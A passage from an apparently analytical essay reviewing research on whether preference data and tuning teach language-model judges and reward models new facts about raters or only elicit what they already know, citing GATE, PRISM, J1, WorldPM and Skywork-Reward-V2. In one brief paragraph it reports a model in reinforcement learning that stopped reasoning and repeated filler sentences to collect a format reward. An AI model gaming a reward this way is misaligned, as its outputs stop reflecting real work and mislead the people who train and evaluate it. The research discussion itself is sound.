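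### When the information comes through a prompt

That sentence changed none of the models' weights. A prompt can supply the fact about the sun in the same way. Any competent model told that a reader prefers poems mentioning the sun could pick the poem that reader prefers nearly every time.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this route with real people. They had GPT-4 question users about their preferences, a method they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They chose three subjects on which, as they put it, no single correct behaviour could be learned in pretraining:

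- which online articles a person would like to read
- when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread
- what a valid email address looks like (the aim was to predict each person's beliefs, not to apply the official standard)

Each participant spent five minutes on one subject. Of the 388 participants, 241 answered GPT-4's questions. Some got yes-or-no questions, some open-ended ones, and some made-up test cases, such as an article they might want to read. Most of the others wrote a description of their preferences, and the rest labelled real articles. GPT-4 then read what the person had written and predicted their answers to new cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer.

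People disagreed a lot. Their answers to a typical question had an entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a split of 77% yes and 23% no. On a question with that split, a model must learn something about the person to predict their answer correctly more than 77% of the time.

After asking a person questions for five minutes, GPT-4 predicted their preferences better than it did with no information about them. The improvement was statistically significant for all three types of question on articles and bread, but on email addresses it was significant only for questions about made-up test cases. Open-ended questions beat every alternative on articles and email addresses, and matched people's own written descriptions on bread. In an earlier version, also called *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions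 in 6 of 10 settings by final score, and in 7 of 10 when faster learning also counted. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

People were poor at describing their own preferences. Those who described the articles they liked rated their descriptions 5.3 out of 7 for coverage, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse.

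In GATE, GPT-4 used what it already knew to choose its questions, such as whether it matters that the bread would feed a starving child. Only the person could answer them. The model had the concepts, as the defender says, but the predictions improved because the person's answers gave it information it didn't have.

Whether a method changes the model's weights is a separate matter:

| | No information about the raters | New information about the raters |
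|---|---|---|
| **Weights stay the same** | Zero-shot prompt | A user's answers placed in the prompt |
| **Weights change** | Tuning on the model's own labels | Tuning on human labels |

Only the methods in the right-hand column could reveal that a reader likes poems about the sun. This also affects premise 4, the claim that a good prompt is enough. A prompted judge can match a tuned one on the sun poems if the prompt states the reader's taste, but someone has to find out that taste first. Comparing the two judges is therefore a fair test of elicitation only if both receive the same information about the raters.

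### What labels from real users add

The sun-loving reader is a made-up example, so it doesn't show how much difference such facts make in practice. Much of the evidence on that comes from PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to replies from AI models in 2023. PRISM records who made each choice, which most preference datasets don't.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, to test how well judges predict the choices of individual users. These are the results for judges built on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta had already tuned for chat:

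| Judge | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, with reasoning | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Prompt with the user's age, gender and similar details | 53.9% | not available |
| Prompt with some of the user's own earlier choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Reward model tuned on many users' choices | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| The same, with a short description of each user's tastes | 64.0% | 72.2% |

Giving the prompted judge a few of the user's own choices improved its accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while demographic details did not help. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice, up to 15, the most the researchers tried.

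But tuning on many users' choices helped far more, adding about 9 points on PRISM and 15 on Chatbot Arena. Including a description of each user barely increased those gains, so most of the benefit apparently came from preferences that these users shared. If premise 1 were true, the model should already have learned those preferences before tuning.

The size of this gap may be misleading for two reasons. Ryan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, which probably made the test unusually hard for prompted judges. The comparison was also unequal, because the reward model for PRISM trained on more than 40,000 pairs, while a typical user had supplied only 22 in total. Personal information might make more of a difference if each user supplied more of it.

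A stronger general model did not close the gap on PRISM, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.5% with a zero-shot prompt, only two points more than Llama. On Chatbot Arena it scored 68.1%, and adding personal information lowered the score slightly. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on the Chatbot Arena data, which is public. If so, part of Gemini's apparent knowledge of people came from preference labels.

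Another experiment with PRISM confirms that shared preferences carry over to new people. *PEBS* (2026) used 21,474 pairs from 1,113 participants to train a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices made by 278 other participants, none of whom had supplied training labels. A model less than a tenth the size scored only about three percentage points lower. Much of what the larger model learned from these labels may therefore have been simple enough for a model that knew far less about people to begin with.

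#### Asking the same people again

Kirk and colleagues tested whether personal data make a model's own replies more popular with the person who supplied them. This is a test of writing and not of judging, but it has a rare advantage: the 530 returning participants compared the models themselves, without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted versions used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Participants saw four replies to the same message and chose their favourite:

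| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Tuned on PRISM, with an adjustment learned from this person's ratings | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Not tuned on PRISM | 22.0% |
| Not tuned on PRISM, but with a description of this person in the prompt | 17.7% |

Again, most of the gain came from pooled ratings. The personal adjustment added about three points, which was on the edge of statistical significance.

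Putting personal information in the prompt gave the worst result, which seems to contradict GATE, but reply length explains much of this. The prompted models wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters compared with 355 for the tuned ones, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After an adjustment for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to come first. The advantage of pooled tuning also shrank a lot, so part of what the model learned from everyone's ratings was to write more. The personally tuned model kept a significant lead over the untuned one, so length does not fully explain its advantage.

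The researchers also used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the participants. They gave it each person's demographic details, account of their own values and four conversations, and had it rank the models. In aggregate, its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the participants', though this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only four models to rank. It picked the individual's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, so their inconsistency can't explain the whole shortfall. GPT-4o predicted overall preferences much better than individual ones, even when given a description of the person.

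### Groups and countries

A model may know the preferences of large groups only partly, because pretraining text contains a lot about these groups but may give a distorted picture of them. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tuned models to predict how different parts of the population answer opinion surveys. Their data covered 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers. Tuning reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, including describing the group in a prompt. Predicting opinions on public questions differs from predicting which of two replies people prefer, but in both tasks the only correct answer is what the group thinks.

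The improvement also extended to surveys and groups that were not in the training data. The models couldn't have learned those groups' views directly from labels that didn't cover them. Tuning may have elicited what the models had already learned from reading about those groups, or it may have taught them something new about how survey answers are generally spread. Both could easily have happened.

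Labels can also fail to supply facts about a group, even when its members do the labelling. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people's preferences in five countries with the default answers of various language models, and found that the answers varied far less than the preferences. As a result, the usual way of collecting preference data failed to capture even major differences in values between people. For example, if two replies to a question about family life take the same view of tradition, labelling that pair can't show how much the annotators value tradition. A judge trained on such data could stop improving well short of what people could have taught it, and its flat learning curve would look just like an elicitation ceiling.

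## Whether more training builds judgment that the model lacked

A model can know what people value and still fail to recognise it in an answer. Suppose the model knows that raters want correct answers. Given two long tax calculations that differ in one line, it may still be unable to tell which is correct. More information about the raters won't help, but training that makes the model better at checking calculations might.

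Premise 3 of the ceiling argument, that reweighting can't take a judge past the untuned model's best judgment, rules out such an improvement. The idea has a mathematical version that comes from how developers train chat assistants by reinforcement learning.

### The reweighting formula

In this kind of training, a model tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. It maximises

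average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. β sets how heavily distance counts. The best possible solution is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

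Take three possible replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation, with invented rewards:

| Reply | Reward | Before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt advice | 0 | 89.9% | 68% | 4% |
| A joke | 1 | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Reassurance, then advice | 5 | 0.1% | 11% | 93% |

With the weaker penalty, the probability of the reassuring reply rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. If it had started at exactly zero, no reward could have raised it, because reweighting multiplies the starting probability. In that sense, reweighting can't create anything. But a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so hardly any response starts at zero.

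How far a response can rise depends on its reward and on β. One response overtakes another when

(its reward − the other's reward) / β > log(the other's old probability / its own)

The reassuring reply becomes more likely than the blunt one once β falls below about 0.74. If its initial probability had been one in a million, β would have to fall below about 0.36. The formula alone therefore sets no useful limit on how much tuning can raise a reply's probability.

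Christian and colleagues use the same formula in reverse to work out which reward would turn one language model into another. Under mild conditions, such a reward always exists. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the reward that turns Gemma into Llama is highest for "Freedom" and almost lowest for "Love". If nearly any model is a reweighted version of any other, saying that tuning "only reweights" places no limit on what the tuned model knows.

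The formula rules out even less for judges. A judge that answers "1" or "2" gives both tokens some probability on every pair, so reweighting can produce any pattern of verdicts, including the right ones for the reader who loves poems about the sun and for the reader who hates them. The formula also takes the reward for each pair as given, so it doesn't describe how a model will judge new pairs that have no reward, which is what held-out accuracy measures. It also doesn't describe the training of an ordinary reward model, which produces a score instead of text.

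### What a model can reach in practice

Li and Liu use the formula to draw a more practical line. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Making a behaviour inside this set more likely is elicitation, and changing the set itself is what they call capability creation. They distinguish four cases:

- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training stabilises it. Many matters of format and style are like this.
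- The behaviour is rare but turns up if the model tries many times. Training can make it common, which may look like a new ability.
- The behaviour depends on a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never gets there. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps may be needed.
- The model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so it needs new information or a different learning process.

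A researcher can tell the second case from the third by sampling the untuned model many times. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so tuning that raises its probability to 93% would count as elicitation. A reply with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in the same number of attempts. The boundary between the two cases therefore depends on the sampling budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed, which plays the same role as the rule R in the definition of latent knowledge. Li and Liu accept that there is no single way to measure accessible support, and their position paper includes no experiments.

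Repeated sampling doesn't work as a test of judges that only give a verdict, because a judge that flips a coin will name the preferred response at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. A correct verdict among the ten doesn't show that the model can find a good reason for it. It would be better to test whether the untuned model ever finds the wrong line in the tax calculation, and whether it can tell that attempt from the ones in which it found nothing.

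Li and Liu also count new information among the things that can extend what a model can reach. By that standard, labels that reveal a rater's taste do more than bring out what the model already knows, even though it could have given each of those verdicts before.

### Information and computation

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle about reinforcement learning that bears on premise 3. Developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs and then use its scores to train an assistant, although they could train the assistant directly on the pairs. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. The reward model's scores for new replies therefore contain no information about human preferences that wasn't already in the labels or the underlying language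 model.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training an assistant directly on preference data produces the same assistant as first training a reward model and then using it to train the assistant. The conditions include perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as the assistants. In practice, using a reward model usually works better.

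They confirmed this with Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version directly on people's preferences between pairs of summaries. For another, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 new summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new preference pair. Both versions used the same training algorithm, and GPT-4o preferred the second version's summaries. The method also improved a model that had already finished direct training, without new human labels.

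They favour the explanation that checking a summary is easier than writing one. The labels are enough to teach a model what a good summary looks like, but not enough to teach it directly how to write one. Once the model can check summaries, reinforcement learning can search for ones that pass. Similarly, a sudoku's clues determine the whole grid, but someone still has to work it out.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

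- When the summaries were only two words long, the detour improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- When the reward was the overlap with a reference summary, the detour brought no improvement. A perfect checker for this task would have to know the reference, and could simply copy it out.

On ordinary summaries, by contrast, the detour stayed 10 to 12 points ahead as the amount of preference data varied. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the model wrote new summaries barely helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more examples.

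These results don't apply directly to a judge, because a judge is already a checker. A one-token verdict is even shorter than a two-word summary, which suggests that reinforcement learning has little to search for. This changes if the judge writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning may be hard to produce, but it can be checked easily during training by comparing the verdict with the label. Reinforcement learning should then help most where the judge can work out the answer from the text, as with the tax calculations, and least where the answer depends on a fact about the raters.

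### Judges that learn to reason

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges this way on 22,000 pairs of responses without human preference labels. For 17,000 pairs, a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the user's request. Each of the other 5,000 contained a correct and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The judge wrote out its reasoning, gave a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if it picked the better response.

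The researchers then tested the judges on people's choices between chatbot answers and on pairs where one answer was objectively correct:

| Judge | Human preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| The same model after J1 training | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, prompted | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| The same model after imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.1% | 71.1% |
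| The same model after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% |

At 70 billion parameters, J1 training added 7.2 points on correctness and only 0.4 on human preferences. Training to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, also improved correctness much more than preferences. We would expect this if reasoning helps a judge work things out but can't supply knowledge of what people like. The smaller model gained about four points on both tests, possibly because it had more trouble with the basic task of judging.

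#### The missing control

The judge may have made these gains without learning anything new. The trained judges typically wrote about 500 tokens of reasoning, and a model can often judge better by doing more computation. If an untrained judge had a 60% chance of being right on every pair and its attempts were independent, the majority verdict of five attempts would be right about 68% of the time.

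A fair comparison would therefore prompt the untrained model to reason and allow it as many tokens and attempts as the trained one. The main results in *J1* don't include this comparison. In those results, only the trained judges got 32 attempts per pair, which raised the larger one's scores by 0.7 points on preferences and 0.8 on correctness. These gains were small, but extra attempts might have helped the untrained model more.

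*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) shows why the control matters. It tested models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that can answer directly or after "thinking". Without any extra training as judges, the models judged chat and reasoning more accurately when they used thinking, which took 1.3 to 2.9 times the computation. Putting seven examples in the prompt helped less and took 7 to 10 times the computation. The judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, also became more accurate with more computation.

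*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges but trained the two kinds by different methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) kept the training procedure fixed and changed only the reward. Judges rewarded just for correct verdicts did not learn to tell reliably whether code was correct. Judges that also had to give sound reasons did much better, and the difference probably comes from what they learned from the reward. Rewarding the reasons alone failed, because the judges then gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. *StepWiser* (2025), which trained judges of individual steps in mathematical reasoning, also found that writing out the reasoning and training by reinforcement learning each contributed.

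Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learning to predict which research idea would succeed stopped reasoning partway through training. It repeated three or four sentences before each answer, which was enough to earn the reward for the right format. A model learning to predict human preferences could do the same.

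### What more preference data adds

If reasoning can't supply facts about raters, those facts have to come from labels. But in the WorldPM experiments with 15 million pairs of forum answers, Wang and colleagues saw steady improvement only on judgments with a definite answer, not on subjective preferences.

Larger models gained much more from the same labels. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six tests of objective correctness. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder ones such as graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The larger models evidently had something that the labels alone could not provide, which supports the weak claim that much of a judge's knowledge comes from pretraining.

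Very early in training, the models were right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which voters preferred the shorter one. The first figure then hardly changed, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. A few labels were enough to pick out the rule that longer is better, and the models used most of the remaining data to learn the exceptions.

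Wang and colleagues then used their models as the starting point for training on three ordinary preference datasets. For the largest model, with an adjustment for style, the results were:

| Later training data | Human preferences, without and with WorldPM | Mathematics, without and with WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% |
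| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% |

The forum votes added one or two points on chatbot preferences and four to seven on mathematics. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest added about three points on preferences and nine on mathematics, although these datasets differ in more than size.

#### Better labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, got well past the high 60s, which WorldPM alone might suggest is the ceiling for judgments of taste. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People carefully labelled a small part of the data. Language models then labelled far more, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as a guide, and reward models helped to filter the rest.

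Their earlier reward model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, and the new one both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy on people's choices between chatbot answers rose from 62.2% to 77.3%, and accuracy on objective correctness rose from 62.5% to 83.4%. Correctness improved more, but the 15-point gain on preferences is large. It also shows that J1's 70-billion-parameter judge, which scored 66.3% on the same preference test, had not reached a limit set by human disagreement. The preference gain may be overstated, however, because the test pairs come from Chatbot Arena. Some of Chatbot Arena's data are public, so training data drawn from more than 40 public sources may include similar pairs.

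The number of pairs mattered less than how carefully the researchers had checked them. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the initial reward model. Training on 290,000 checked pairs was enough to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes a related approach, giving some pairs more weight than others when training reward models.

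Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking labels. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate trial, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had written guidance, search engines and AI tools improved it by 3.2. A person who looks up a fact or runs the code can add information to the label that neither the person nor the model had before. The labels therefore did more than identify a concept the model already had, although most of these benchmarks measure correctness rather than taste.

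The starting model still made a difference. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on human preferences, almost seven points below the Llama model of the same size. But Qwen3-0.6B scored 65.3%, more than the earlier Llama reward model, which has about 13 times as many parameters. At least on this test, good labels can more than make up for a much weaker starting model.

Even 26 million pairs did not cover everything people care about. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on predicting whether people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. The model predicted 52.9% of 291 clear choices correctly, less than the 55.0% it would have scored by always picking the more popular kind of reply. It chose the reply that used the memories 81.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. When the researchers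 removed the memories from its input, its accuracy rose to 58.8%. The memories probably lowered its accuracy because it had learned to reward replies that use whatever is in the prompt.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that one smooth curve fitted the gains of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied all the labels and also measured the gains, so the curve describes how well small models learn to produce answers that the larger model scores highly. The experiment doesn't settle how much models can gain from human labels.

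### Leanings that labels are slow to change

The effect of labels also depends on what a reward model inherits from its pretrained model. The contrast that Christian and colleagues found between "Love" and "Freedom" is part of a broader pattern. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "family" and "friends". The same difference appears in the probabilities that the pretrained models give these words before any tuning.

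Overcoming most of this difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and it mattered little which of two datasets they came from. In a run on 77,000 pairs, however, the gap stopped narrowing after about a third of the training, and continuing to train on the same kind of data did not close it.

Even 100,000 pairs didn't remove the difference between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two families. The Qwen models leaned further towards relationships than Gemma's. A larger model may also start with a stronger leaning. When the researchers compared Llama and Gemma chat models of many sizes, the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with the size of either model.

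Another of the experiments supports the explanation that the change was slow because few ordinary preference pairs bear on these values. To test their way of measuring values, Christian and colleagues tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. This was enough to produce an "authoritarian" version whose new leaning they could detect. They tuned a language model rather than a reward model, but the result suggests that labels aimed directly at a value could change a reward model much faster than 100,000 labels about other things.
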